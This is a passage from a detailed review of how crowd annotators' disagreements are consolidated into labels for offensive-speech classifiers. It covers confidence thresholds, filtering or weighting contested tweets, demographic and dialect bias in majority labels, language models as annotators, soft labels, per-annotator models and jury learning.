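The platform can also keep collecting answers until the confidence reaches a set level, an option described in Appen's *Glossary*. This makes contested posts look clearer. If half of all annotators would call a post offensive, five equally trusted annotators would reach a confidence of 0.70 on it 37.5% of the time. If the platform starts with three annotators, adds up to two more, and stops as soon as the confidence reaches 0.70, it would reach that level 62.5% of the time, because it can stop at a three-to-one vote.

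Merging the hateful and offensive classes creates another problem, because CrowdFlower's confidence scores predate the merge. A cut-off of 0.70 can remove a tweet that two annotators called offensive and one called hateful, even though all three found it objectionable.

### SOLID and the confidence of a trained model

Trained classifiers also produce scores that researchers call confidence. In *SOLID*, Rosenthal, Atanasova and colleagues (2020) used these scores to label nine million tweets without asking annotators about each one. They trained four models on OLID, the Twitter dataset with a broad offensive class, and averaged the models' scores for "offensive". For training, they labelled tweets averaging below 0.20 "not offensive" and those above 0.70 "offensive", and left out the rest.

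A cut-off of 0.70 means different things on the CrowdFlower and SOLID scales. A CrowdFlower score measures confidence in the winning label, so a low score means that annotators disagreed. A SOLID score measures confidence that the tweet is offensive, so a score near zero means that the models confidently classified the tweet as not offensive. The models gave one joke about a pelican scores between 0.30 and 0.66. The average of 0.51 doesn't mean that half of readers would find the joke offensive, and its human label was "not offensive".

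Rosenthal and colleagues also used the models' scores to divide a test set into easy and hard tweets. BERT's macro F1 was 0.983 on the easy tweets and between 0.557 and 0.570 on the hard ones, depending on its training data. Part of this gap arises because BERT's own scores helped determine which tweets counted as easy. Nobody checked the labels of the 2,500 easy tweets that the models scored as harmless. A list of 22 curse words scored 0.936 on the easy tweets and 0.580 on the hard ones, so the models' confidence seems to have depended heavily on swearing.

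Training on tweets filtered by model confidence gave mixed results. Adding selected SOLID tweets to OLID raised the score of FastText, a simple word-based model, from 0.662 to 0.720 on OLID's test set, but lowered BERT's score slightly, from 0.816 to 0.809.

Models are also poor at predicting which posts will divide annotators, so finding out whether people disagree about a post still requires asking several of them. Bazaid and Zubiaga paired contested comments with unanimous ones. Their best fine-tuned Arabic model was less certain about the contested comment in 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 59% to 60% for a simple word-frequency model and 54% to 62% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, depending on the prompt and dialect.

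### Training on clear and contested tweets

*Agreeing to Disagree* tested whether contested posts make worse training data. It divided its tweets into those with 5-0, 4-1 and 3-2 votes and took 900 from each group for training. Each set had 300 tweets on each of the three topics, and half were offensive by majority vote. The study trained BERT on each set and on combinations of them, then tested it on held-back tweets. It also tried training BERT on the Founta data first.

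The scores below are F1, averaged over the three topics.

| Training tweets | Number | BERT | BERT, trained on Founta data first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous (5-0) | 900 | 0.746 | 0.757 |
| Four to one | 900 | 0.734 | 0.753 |
| Three to two | 900 | 0.639 | 0.683 |
| Three to two, random labels | 900 | 0.505 | 0.576 |
| Unanimous and four to one | 1,800 | 0.755 | 0.756 |
| Four to one and three to two | 1,800 | 0.728 | 0.724 |
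| Unanimous and three to two | 1,800 | 0.723 | 0.730 |
| All three | 2,700 | 0.745 | 0.752 |

With 900 tweets, training on unanimous votes beat training on narrow, three-to-two votes by almost 11 points. Training on the narrowly split tweets also did worse than training only on the older Founta data, which scored 0.667 without any tweets on the right topics. But the narrow labels were still far better than random ones, so a three-to-two majority contains some information about the tweet, even though another panel might have reached the opposite result.

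Someone who has already paid for all 2,700 labels gains little by discarding the contested tweets. Removing the three-to-two tweets raises the score from 0.745 to 0.755, but removing the four-to-one tweets as well lowers it to 0.746. Together these two groups make up two-thirds of the data, yet including them barely changes the score.

The one-point gain from removing only the narrow splits was also inconsistent. On the election tweets, removing them lowered the score from 0.742 to 0.732. When the researchers trained on two topics and tested on the third, removing narrow splits again raised the average by one point but lowered the score on Black Lives Matter tweets from 0.737 to 0.696.

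A later experiment on the same dataset supports keeping contested tweets. In *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B language model on 1,800 tweets from each agreement level and on combinations of levels. The figures are percentages of test tweets the model classified correctly.

| Training tweets | All test tweets | Unanimous test tweets | Three-to-two test tweets |
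|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 85.2 | 54.1 |
| Unanimous | 75.8 | 89.0 | 58.2 |
| Four to one | 77.0 | 90.4 | 59.7 |
| Three to two | 74.0 | 86.5 | 56.3 |
| Unanimous and four to one | 80.3 | 93.3 | 60.9 |
| Unanimous and three to two | 79.3 | 92.5 | 60.2 |
| Four to one and three to two | 82.5 | 95.2 | 61.8 |
| All three | 84.2 | 96.0 | 64.4 |

Training on all three levels of agreement worked best, even for unanimous test tweets. This could be partly because the combined sets were larger. But the three combinations of two levels should be the same size, and the best of them had no unanimous tweets.

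Class balance may have helped too. If Lu and colleagues drew tweets at random within each agreement level, only about 17% of the unanimous training tweets were offensive, compared with a third of the test tweets. Class balance can't be the whole explanation, because combining unanimous and three-to-two tweets would bring the offensive share to about 31%, close to that of the test set, yet this combination performed worst of the three.

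Removing contested posts from training is therefore hard to justify when a project has plenty of data and a capable model. Dehghan and colleagues' Turkish experiment also counts against removal, since training only on unanimous tweets lowered the score on the broader test set by ten points compared with training on all tweets that had a clear winning label. Removal makes more sense for a small dataset with many careless annotators, whose disagreements contain little information.

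### Cleaner training data or an easier test

Removing contested posts from a dataset before splitting it into training and test sets gives the classifier both clearer examples to learn from and an easier test. If its score rises, either change could be responsible. *Agreeing to Disagree* reports results for enough combinations of training and test sets to separate the two effects.

| Training tweets | Tested on unanimous | Tested on four to one | Tested on three to two |
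|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and four to one | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |
| Unanimous | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| Three to two | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |

BERT scores 0.745 when trained and tested on tweets from all three agreement levels. Training it only on tweets that annotators labeled unanimously, with the same test set, gives 0.746. Removing contested tweets from the test set as well gives 0.847, so almost all of the ten-point improvement comes from the easier test.

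Training on tweets that annotators agreed on can substantially improve a classifier, but mostly on test tweets that they also agreed on. Replacing 900 training tweets on which annotators split three to two with 900 unanimous ones raised the score on unanimous test tweets from 0.662 to 0.847, but lowered it on three-to-two test tweets from 0.567 to 0.552.

The same problem affects comparisons between published systems. Most entries in OffensEval 2020 scored above 0.90 on English tweets. *Agreeing to Disagree* recalculated the scores of 81 entries by agreement level, using the 1,173 test tweets it had relabelled.

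| Votes on the test tweets | Number of tweets | Average F1 of 81 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 887 | 0.915 |
| Four to one | 173 | 0.817 |
| Three to two | 113 | 0.656 |

Tweets that annotators labeled unanimously made up 76% of the sample, so they largely determined the overall scores. The researchers argue that test sets should include more contested posts to avoid overestimating how well classifiers work. But they also estimate that annotators would have agreed unanimously on 69% of the original pool of 400,000 tweets. A high OffensEval score may therefore be a reasonable guide to performance on a typical stream of tweets but a poor guide to performance on contested ones. Reporting scores separately by agreement level would show performance on both.

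A low score on contested tweets is partly due to the labels, because a classifier can't reliably predict a label that a second panel would often reverse. Some tweets with a three-to-two vote would divide the wider population less evenly, so the score can probably improve somewhat, but one near 0.9 would be suspicious.

Stronger models still do worse on contested posts than on unanimous ones. In Lu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's F1 was 85.2% on unanimous tweets and 57.1% on tweets that split annotators three to two. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that GPT-5.6 Terra and two fine-tuned Arabic models were wrong on 30% to 45% of contested comments and 9% to 23% of unanimous ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar pattern across 13 language models. In studies with relatively reliable human labels, the models' average agreement with a held-out human annotator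 was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones.

### How filtering changes the class balance

Removing contested posts also removes more offensive posts than harmless ones. In the full dataset behind *Agreeing to Disagree*, the share of offensive posts rises steadily as annotator agreement falls.

| Votes | Tweets | Labelled offensive by majority | Offensive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,535 | 866 | 19% |
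| Four to one | 3,156 | 1,113 | 35% |
| Three to two | 3,062 | 1,389 | 45% |
| All | 10,753 | 3,368 | 31% |

Keeping only the tweets on which all annotators agreed would discard 74% of the offensive tweets but only 50% of the others. People can easily agree that a weather report is harmless, but some may not find even a fairly rude tweet offensive. If 98% of annotators would call a tweet harmless, five of them will all do so 90% of the time, whereas if 90% would call a tweet offensive, all five will do so only 59% of the time.

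Removing contested posts can severely shrink a rare class. Keeping only the tweets in the Davidson data that annotators labeled unanimously would cut the hateful class from 5.8% of the tweets to about 2%, leaving some 320 examples.

A classifier trained on the filtered posts may underestimate how common offensive posts are and flag too few. Researchers can correct the proportions by choosing equal numbers of posts from each class, as *Agreeing to Disagree* did for training. Its experiments therefore don't show what happens when a dataset is filtered and the resulting class proportions are left uncorrected.

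Balancing the classes does not bring back the kinds of posts that filtering removed. The researchers found that tweets that split annotators three to two often depended on missing context, expressed anger without a target, or asked rhetorical questions. A training set without them could have the right number of offensive tweets but too many obvious insults.

The change in the balance of offensive and harmless tweets also affects test scores. A program that never flagged anything would be 81% accurate on the unanimous tweets and 55% accurate on the three-to-two ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on the three-to-two tweets was 59.9%, only about five points higher. Precision, however, can be lower on the unanimous tweets because fewer of them are offensive. A classifier that caught 80% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones would have a precision of 65% on the unanimous tweets, 19%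 of which are offensive, and 87% on the three-to-two tweets, 45% of which are.

### Weighting contested posts instead of removing them

Developers can also keep every post but give contested ones less influence. During training, a classifier's loss measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and the training procedure tries to reduce the total loss. Developers can multiply each post's loss by a weight before adding them up:

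total loss = sum of (weight of each post × loss on that post)

Weighting each post by its confidence score is a mild adjustment, since an error on a two-to-one post still counts two-thirds as much as an error on a unanimous one. If every contested tweet in the CrowdFlower dataset had split two to one, contested tweets would have 62% of the total weight in ordinary training and 53% with confidence weighting. Weighting by the winning margin, which is 0.33 for a two-to-one vote, is a stronger adjustment and would reduce the contested tweets' share to 36%.

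Weighting posts by agreement changes the class balance much less than removing contested posts. Offensive tweets make up 31% of the *Agreeing to Disagree* tweets, but only 19% of the unanimous ones. If all the tweets were kept and given weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 for the three agreement levels, offensive tweets would have 29% of the total weight.

The experiment with random labels gives some indirect support for weighting. Adding 900 tweets on which annotators split three to two to 900 unanimous ones lowered BERT's score from 0.746 to 0.723, which suggests that the contested tweets had too much influence. Adding the same tweets with random labels lowered it to 0.684, so the real labels carried some information. Given both findings, it would be sensible to give contested tweets a weight between zero and one, although the researchers did not test this.

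More direct evidence comes from misinformation research. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection* (2024) weighted training examples by their annotators' reliability. It estimated reliability from how often annotators agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers, without using a requester's test questions. BERT and Llama both performed best when the weights used both kinds of agreement. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) presents the method as a general framework for managing annotation.

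That result may not carry over to offensive speech. Whether a post contains misinformation usually depends on facts, so an annotator who often disagrees with others may be wrong more often. The same calculation could give a low reliability score to an annotator whose threshold for offence is unusual but consistent. Including agreement with their own earlier answers would raise that annotator's score, but their disagreement with others would still lower it.

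Weighting by confidence also keeps only the winning label. If two annotators call a tweet offensive and the third does not, the third answer reduces the tweet's influence on training, but the classifier's target is still entirely "offensive".

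## Whose judgments the consolidated label represents

Labels decided by two votes to one still represent the annotators as a group if everyone is outvoted about equally often, but if the same people keep being outvoted, the labels represent only the others' judgments. Checking for this requires each annotator's individual answers, so the evidence comes from datasets other than CrowdFlower's.

### Who disagrees with the majority

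Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely each annotator's answers matched the majority labels for the same texts. They did this separately for each of eight yes-or-no tasks from three datasets. One task was on hate speech, one was on whether a text was positive, and six were on emotions such as joy and disgust.

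Majority vote represented some annotators poorly. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority, and about a third of the 1,481 people who judged positivity also had very low scores. Even these scores overstate agreement, because each annotator's own answer helps decide the majority. If three people labelled posts by tossing coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time, a kappa of 0.5.

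Some low scorers may have been careless, so Prabhakaran and colleagues also compared demographic groups, using the positivity dataset. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority, and Black annotators had an average of 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

The finding that White annotators match the majority better than Black annotators is weak evidence about offensive speech. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) reports that the annotators were all over 50 and were judging whether texts were positive. Their agreement scores also varied far more within each group than between the groups. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen White annotator would match the majority better than a randomly chosen Black annotator only about 55% of the time. The result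 may be less certain than it looks, because the published test implies about 2,390 observations, while the dataset has 1,481 annotators. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) nevertheless cites the finding as evidence that consolidated labels in general fit White annotators better.

### What the outvoted annotators said about sexism

Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, examined the outvoted answers. One of their datasets has 5,700 tweets, each labelled by five crowd workers. The other, EDOS, has 20,000 posts from Gab and Reddit, each labelled by three trained annotators, with an expert settling disagreements. The researchers compared majority vote with a minority rule, which gives each post the answer the fewest annotators chose. Unanimous posts keep their label under both rules.

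They conclude that majority vote may exclude people who are more sensitive to sexism, but their figures for the tweets only partly support this. Annotators were unanimous on 66% of the tweets. Using the minority's label instead reverses the other 34%, yet the share labelled sexist rises by only about three points, from 31.5% to 34.3%. The outvoted annotators must therefore have seen sexism that the majority didn't in about 18% of the tweets, and no sexism where the majority did in nearly as many, about 16%.

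The minority rule had a larger effect on the 11 types of sexism in EDOS. Five types that the researchers consider harder to spot, including backhanded compliments and condescending advice, made up 26% of the minority labels, 11% of the majority labels and 12% of the expert's. For example, one post contained a joke that a woman who drove into a garage door was good at stunt work. The majority labeled it a descriptive attack, and the minority labeled it a backhanded compliment.

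Part of this increase is automatic, because a rule that picks the least popular answer on every post will favour rare classes, even if annotators chose them by mistake. The size of the increase is also uncertain. In one comparison, condescending advice rises from 0.9% of majority labels to 4.6% of minority labels, but the paper's figures for its test data show a smaller rise, from 3.3% to 4.1%.

An expert reviewed 100 contested posts from each dataset to find out how many minority answers were mistakes. The expert judged 69% of the disagreements over tweets and 76% of those in EDOS to be valid differences of opinion. An answer counted as valid if someone could explain and justify it, which is a fairly lenient standard. In EDOS, most of the valid disagreements came from annotators choosing among several suitable labels, for example when a post was both dehumanising and full of slurs. Merging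 the types of sexism into one class would remove these disagreements.

Pandya and colleagues then trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on each set of labels. The table shows the percentage of posts labelled sexist in the data and in the models' output.

| Dataset | Source of the label | Majority vote | Minority rule | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Annotators | 31.5 | 34.3 | 2.9 |
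| Tweets | BERT | 31.5 | 43.4 | 11.9 |
| Tweets | RoBERTa | 28.3 | 48.6 | 20.3 |
| EDOS | Annotators | 24.4 | 27.9 | 3.5 |
| EDOS | BERT | 22.6 | 30.2 | 7.6 |
| EDOS | RoBERTa | 19.5 | 25.0 | 5.5 |

The models amplified the difference between the rules, especially for tweets. (The paper also gives BERT's difference for tweets as 9.9 points, so one of its figures must be wrong.) But the minority labels were harder to learn, with BERT's macro F1 on the tweets at 0.69, compared with 0.83 for majority labels, so some of the extra "sexist" outputs may come from confusing training data.

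Rare classes could also become rarer in a trained model's output. Condescending advice made up 3.3% of the majority labels in the EDOS test data, but only 0.15% of the output of either model trained on majority labels. The effect on the other rare types was less consistent, perhaps because the models had too few examples to learn from.

### When the targeted group is outnumbered

An annotator who gives a minority answer does not necessarily belong to a minority group. Fleisig and colleagues focus on posts that may demean a particular group, and argue that its members are usually well placed to judge such posts, because they are the people who could be harmed and are likely to have relevant experience. But they may be a small part of the annotator pool.

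*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs* (Alipour, Sen et al., 2024) compares five datasets, and in four of them Black people make up between 4% and 13% of the annotators. If a requester draws five people at random from a pool that is 13% Black, the panel will have no Black members about half the time and a Black majority only 2% of the time. Even if every Black annotator found a post offensive, their votes alone would almost never decide its label.

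Other groups can be outnumbered in the same way. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of crowd workers, most of whom are younger.

Fleisig and colleagues built a model that estimates how members of the targeted group would rate a comment on a scale from 0 to 4. Its average error in predicting the group's mean rating was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. The lower error shows that the group's ratings are partly predictable, but not how often they differ from the majority's. For individual ratings, adding either demographic details or survey answers about annotators' opinions and experiences online reduced the error from 0.88 to 0.79.

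### Crowd workers and activists

Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, found that crowd workers were more likely than better-informed annotators to label tweets as hate speech. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled 6,909 tweets, and CrowdFlower workers then labelled the same tweets.

| Labels | Racism | Sexism | Both | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | 1.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% | 15.2% |
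| Crowd workers, majority vote | 5.8% | 19.0% | 1.5% | 26.3% |
| Crowd workers, unanimous answers | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0.1% | 14.8% |

The crowd's majority labels had a kappa of only 0.34 with the activists' labels. For tweets on which all the crowd workers agreed, it was 0.70. Those tweets were probably easier, so a unanimity rule might not work as well on the rest. Waseem suggests using the crowd for clear cases and asking experts mainly about contested ones.

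The activists had specialist knowledge and political commitments, so they were not a neutral standard either. The dataset treats them as one annotator to protect their privacy, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed among themselves. Unlike the crowd workers, they could also skip tweets they were unsure about.

Classifiers trained on the activists' labels reached an F1 of 91 with the best set of features, compared with 84 for those trained on the crowd's majority labels. But each classifier was tested on labels from the same group that labeled its training data. The baseline scores differed by almost as much, 78 to 71, so most of the gap may be because the activists' labels were easier to predict.

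In *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020) used most of these tweets to look for opposing camps of annotators. They tried every way of splitting the annotators into two groups and kept the split with the most polarized answers. If the groups were real camps, annotators should agree much more within their group than across all annotators. But agreement (kappa) on racism was 0.23 among all annotators and 0.22 and 0.25 within the two groups. On sexism, it was 0.58 overall and 0.53 and 0.64 within the groups.

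Even without clear groups among the annotators, the choice of whose votes were counted affected the classifier. A model trained on all annotators' majority labels for sexism had a recall of 71% and a precision of 81%. Training it on only one group's majority labels raised recall to 91% and lowered precision to 72%. Both versions were scored against all annotators' majority labels.

### African American English

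African American English is a set of varieties of US English common among, but not limited to, Black speakers. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) used the words in each tweet to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English. Tweets with higher estimates more often had the label "offensive" in the Davidson data (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the Founta data (0.35).

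Classifiers trained on these labels wrongly flagged tweets in African American English as offensive far more often than tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English.

| Training data | False accusation | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The classifiers also flagged new tweets in African American English at least twice as often as White-aligned ones. When the researchers grouped tweets by users' self-reported race instead of dialect, tweets by African Americans were about 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as offensive as those by White users. The researchers acknowledge that these comparisons assume tweets from the two groups are equally toxic on average. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found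 racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets, so the bias isn't limited to one team's labels.

Sampling probably explains part of the association. The keyword search behind the Davidson data could pick up everyday tweets in African American English because they contained reclaimed slurs. Some words that indicate the dialect are also swear words, which links the dialect estimate to the offensive label. But the association was almost as strong in the Founta data, which used a different sampling method.

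**Instructions** also affect workers' judgments. Sap and colleagues gave separate groups of crowd workers different instructions for judging the same 1,351 tweets. Workers with no information about dialect judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1% when workers were asked to consider the author's likely race. Differences between tweets can't explain this drop. However, three-quarters of the workers were White, and some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

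The case against consolidation is weaker. If majority vote caused the bias by outvoting Black annotators, Black annotators should find tweets in African American English less offensive than White annotators do. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people to rate 15 posts and found no significant difference between the two groups on these tweets. Only five of the posts were in African American English, but the result suggests that the majority label mostly reflects a judgment that Black and White annotators share.

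Majority vote can still magnify a change in annotators' judgments. Suppose each of five annotators independently has a 42.5% chance of calling a tweet offensive. A majority will then call it offensive about 36% of the time. If better instructions lower each annotator's chance to 30.1%, the majority figure falls to about 16%, so a drop of about 12 points in each annotator's chance produces a drop of about 20 points in the chance of an offensive label.

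Attitudes predicted some ratings better than race did. In a second study by Sap and colleagues, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservatives rated tweets in African American English as somewhat more offensive and more racist. The clearest pattern was in the first study, where people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist, with a correlation of −0.57. Black annotators found these posts slightly more offensive than White annotators did, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. A racially diverse panel can therefore still overrepresent some attitudes.

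### Is the majority label unfair?

The argument that majority labels are unfair rests on two claims. The first is that groups judge posts differently, and that new annotators from the same groups would differ in the same way. If so, majority vote will repeatedly override a small group's view, and classifiers will learn from the resulting labels. The second is that the small group's view deserves more weight than its numbers give it, at least when a post attacks its members.

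One objection is that group averages hide differences among individuals. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on answers from 5,002 annotators of toxic comments. Adding their gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve its predictions, and assigning annotators to random groups worked about as well. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that training larger language models on demographic details helped little, but training them on individuals' answers helped considerably.

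These results seem to conflict with those of Fleisig and colleagues, who improved their predictions by adding demographic details. The results probably differ because the baselines did. Fleisig and colleagues' baseline model used only the comment, whereas Orlikowski and colleagues' baseline was already trained on each annotator's other answers. Demographics can be useful when nothing else is known about a person, but they add little once that person's past answers are available.

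The fairness argument applies even when members of a group disagree with one another. If Black annotators are outvoted more often on average, the labels represent them less well, even if many individual Black annotators agree with the majority. But disagreement within groups undermines the common remedy of asking one member and treating the answer as the group's view.

Another objection is that some outvoted answers are mistakes. In the samples reviewed for Pandya and colleagues, roughly a quarter to a third of the disagreements were not valid differences of opinion. This is a good reason not to adopt every minority answer, but mistakes don't explain why one group would be outvoted more often than another, unless that group also makes more of them.

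Giving the targeted group extra weight also creates problems. It requires working out whom a post targets, and the program that Fleisig and colleagues built for this identified all the right groups in only 58 of 100 test comments. Some posts set two groups against each other. Members of a group may also disagree with each other, as people did when asked about their own communities' reclaimed slurs.

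A platform that applies one written rule to all users could reply that its labels aren't meant to record opinions. That is reasonable, but someone still has to decide whether the rule is fair, and the position doesn't justify unequal errors. If the rule doesn't mention dialect, a classifier that wrongly flags 46% of one dialect's tweets and 9% of another's is applying it badly.

The case for giving a targeted group more weight is therefore strongest when labels are meant to record who finds a post offensive and the group's members are known to judge such posts differently. Extra weight helps less with African American English, where better sampling and instructions would probably do more than a new counting rule. Pandya and colleagues also recommend choosing the counting rule to suit its use, so a video stream that tolerates no sexism might act on a minority's objections. In *The Perspectivist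 Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) caution that treating disagreement as information also brings practical and ethical problems.

### Language models as annotators

Many researchers now use large language models instead of crowd workers to label text. A single model's labels don't come from a majority vote, but they can still resemble some people's judgments more than others'.

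Alipour and colleagues compared two models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with about 220,000 human answers from five datasets on offensive or hateful language. In all five, the models' answers matched those of White annotators more closely than those of Black annotators. Other apparent biases, such as a closer match with women, varied across datasets.

In one dataset, GPT-4o mini's ratings correlated at 0.67 with White annotators' average ratings and at 0.42 with Black annotators' average ratings. Part of that gap probably arises because there were six times as many White annotators, which makes their averages less noisy. The gap was smaller for individual answers. After adjusting for how divisive each post was and how sensitive each annotator was, a model that matched 60% of White annotators' answers would match about 57% of Black annotators' answers. Race, gender and dataset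 explained only 1.5% of the variation in whether a model and a person agreed, and the full set of factors explained 21%.

Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 newer models with public weights. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the points on a five-point scale with the spread of answers from each group of annotators. On three tasks, including rating how offensive Reddit comments were, the models generally came closest to White and college-educated annotators. For models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between how closely they matched White annotators and how closely they matched Black annotators was equivalent to moving about a fifth of the answers by one point on the scale. The gap shrank when the researchers adjusted for the number of annotators in each group.

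Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group often made its offensiveness ratings match that group's ratings less well. When Occhipinti and colleagues asked instruction-trained models to answer as a Black annotator, their match with real Black annotators fell by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models exaggerated a real difference, raising their ratings by 0.080 when Black annotators' ratings were only 0.052 above average. They also raised their ratings by 0.039 when asked to answer as women, whose real ratings were almost exactly average. Versions of the models without instruction training did not show this pattern and usually improved when given a profile.

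Race in the United States is only one of the relevant divisions. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with content moderation annotators from several parts of the world. In tests across datasets, the models were consistently furthest from men aged 18 to 30 in sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania. In tests on a single dataset, the closest and furthest groups varied by model.

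A majority vote among several language models will still lean towards one group's judgments if most of the models do.

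## Training on the spread of answers instead of one label

Every rule described so far, from majority vote to Dawid-Skene, turns the annotators' answers into one label before training begins. A developer who has the individual answers can instead train a classifier on all of them. The classifier then estimates how many people would call a post offensive, or which people would, and someone decides afterwards what to do with the post.

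### Soft labels

A soft label is a training target that keeps the shares of answers. If two annotators call a post offensive and a third does not, the majority label is 1 for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive", while the soft label is 0.67 and 0.33. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which works with either target:

loss = −Σ (target for option *j*) × ln(classifier's probability for option *j*)

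Suppose the classifier gives this post a 0.9 probability of being offensive. With the majority label, the loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. With the soft label, it is −(2/3 × ln 0.9 + 1/3 × ln 0.1), or 0.838. Some researchers use KL divergence instead, which subtracts the lowest loss the soft label allows (0.637 for a two-to-one split), so that a perfect match scores zero. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on the classifier, so subtracting it doesn't change the training.

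| Classifier's probability for "offensive" | Loss with majority label | Loss with soft label | KL divergence from soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.057 |
| 0.67 | 0.405 | 0.637 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.838 | 0.201 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.542 | 0.905 |

A classifier trained on the majority label can always reduce its loss by moving its predicted probability closer to 1, whereas the loss on the soft label is lowest at 0.67 and climbs steeply as the probability approaches 1. Weighting posts by confidence doesn't discourage near-certain predictions in this way, because the target is still the majority label.

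A soft label from three people is a rough estimate. If 40% of all possible annotators would call a post offensive, a panel of three can only produce 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Over many such panels, the soft labels average 0.40, while the majority labels average 0.35. For a post that 10% would call offensive, the averages are 0.10 and 0.03. A classifier trained on many similar posts can therefore learn the true share from soft labels but not from majority labels.

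Users of the CrowdFlower dataset can build soft labels for only some of its tweets. After the hateful and offensive classes are merged, a tweet labeled "not offensive" with 0.67 confidence has a soft label of 0.33 offensive. For a tweet labeled "offensive" with the same confidence, the soft label could be 0.67 or 1, depending on whether the remaining annotators chose "not offensive" or "hateful".

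### One output per annotator

Soft labels record how many annotators objected but not which ones. *Dealing with Disagreements* preserves each annotator's answers by giving the classifier a separate output for each person. BERT turns a post into 768 numbers, and a small layer for each annotator turns those numbers into a prediction of that person's answer. All the layers share the same BERT model, so each benefits from posts that its annotator never saw.

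The loss on a post is the sum of the losses for the annotators who labelled it, and the outputs for everyone else add nothing. If A and B called a post offensive, C did not, and the model gives them "offensive" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.7, or 0.973. For a new post, the model predicts every annotator's answer and takes a majority vote. The vote therefore happens after training and includes predicted answers for people who never read the post.

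A test of this approach used the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 annotators labelled 27,665 posts, with about three annotators per post. The model reached an F1 of 59.5 in predicting the majority label, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels, and took only about 9% longer to train. Eighteen separate models, one per annotator, scored 53.5 because each learned only from the posts its annotator had labelled. Training them took nearly eight times as long as training the majority-label model.

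The gain came from fewer false alarms. Precision rose from 49.5% to 59.0%, but recall fell from 68.8% to 60.0%, so the new model also missed more hateful posts. A stricter cut-off on the ordinary model would also have raised precision and lowered recall, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain that would have produced.

On six emotion-detection tasks with 82 annotators, the per-annotator model scored higher than the ordinary one on only two. Many annotators had given too few answers, and some had never marked a particular emotion as present. After the researchers dropped everyone with 1,000 answers or fewer, the per-annotator model scored higher on four of the six tasks, though the two models' score ranges still largely overlapped.

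Separate outputs also give a simple measure of the model's uncertainty. If a share *p* of the outputs call a post hateful, their variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which runs from 0 when they all agree to 0.25 when they split evenly. On the Gab posts, the variance averaged 0.049 when the model's majority vote was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. It tracked actual disagreement among annotators better than two standard measures of a classifier's uncertainty. A platform could send posts with high variance to a human moderator, but it wouldn't need separate outputs just for this, because a model trained directly to predict disagreement did about as well.

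This design suits a small group of annotators who each label thousands of posts. It works poorly for large crowds because a dataset with 8,000 annotators would need 8,000 outputs, most with very little training data.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a model that predicts how individual people in a much larger crowd would answer. Its dataset has 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Most people rated only about 20 comments. The model combines a comment's text with what it has learned about each annotator and their groups, much as a film service predicts a viewer's ratings using those of people with similar tastes.

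The user then decides whose predicted answers count. They fill twelve seats by describing the jurors, for example six women and six men with a certain mix of races and political views. For each new comment, the program does the following:

1. It draws annotators from the dataset who fit the descriptions.
2. It predicts each juror's rating and averages the twelve.
3. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the averages.
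4. It calls the comment toxic if the median is at least 1, which means "slightly toxic".

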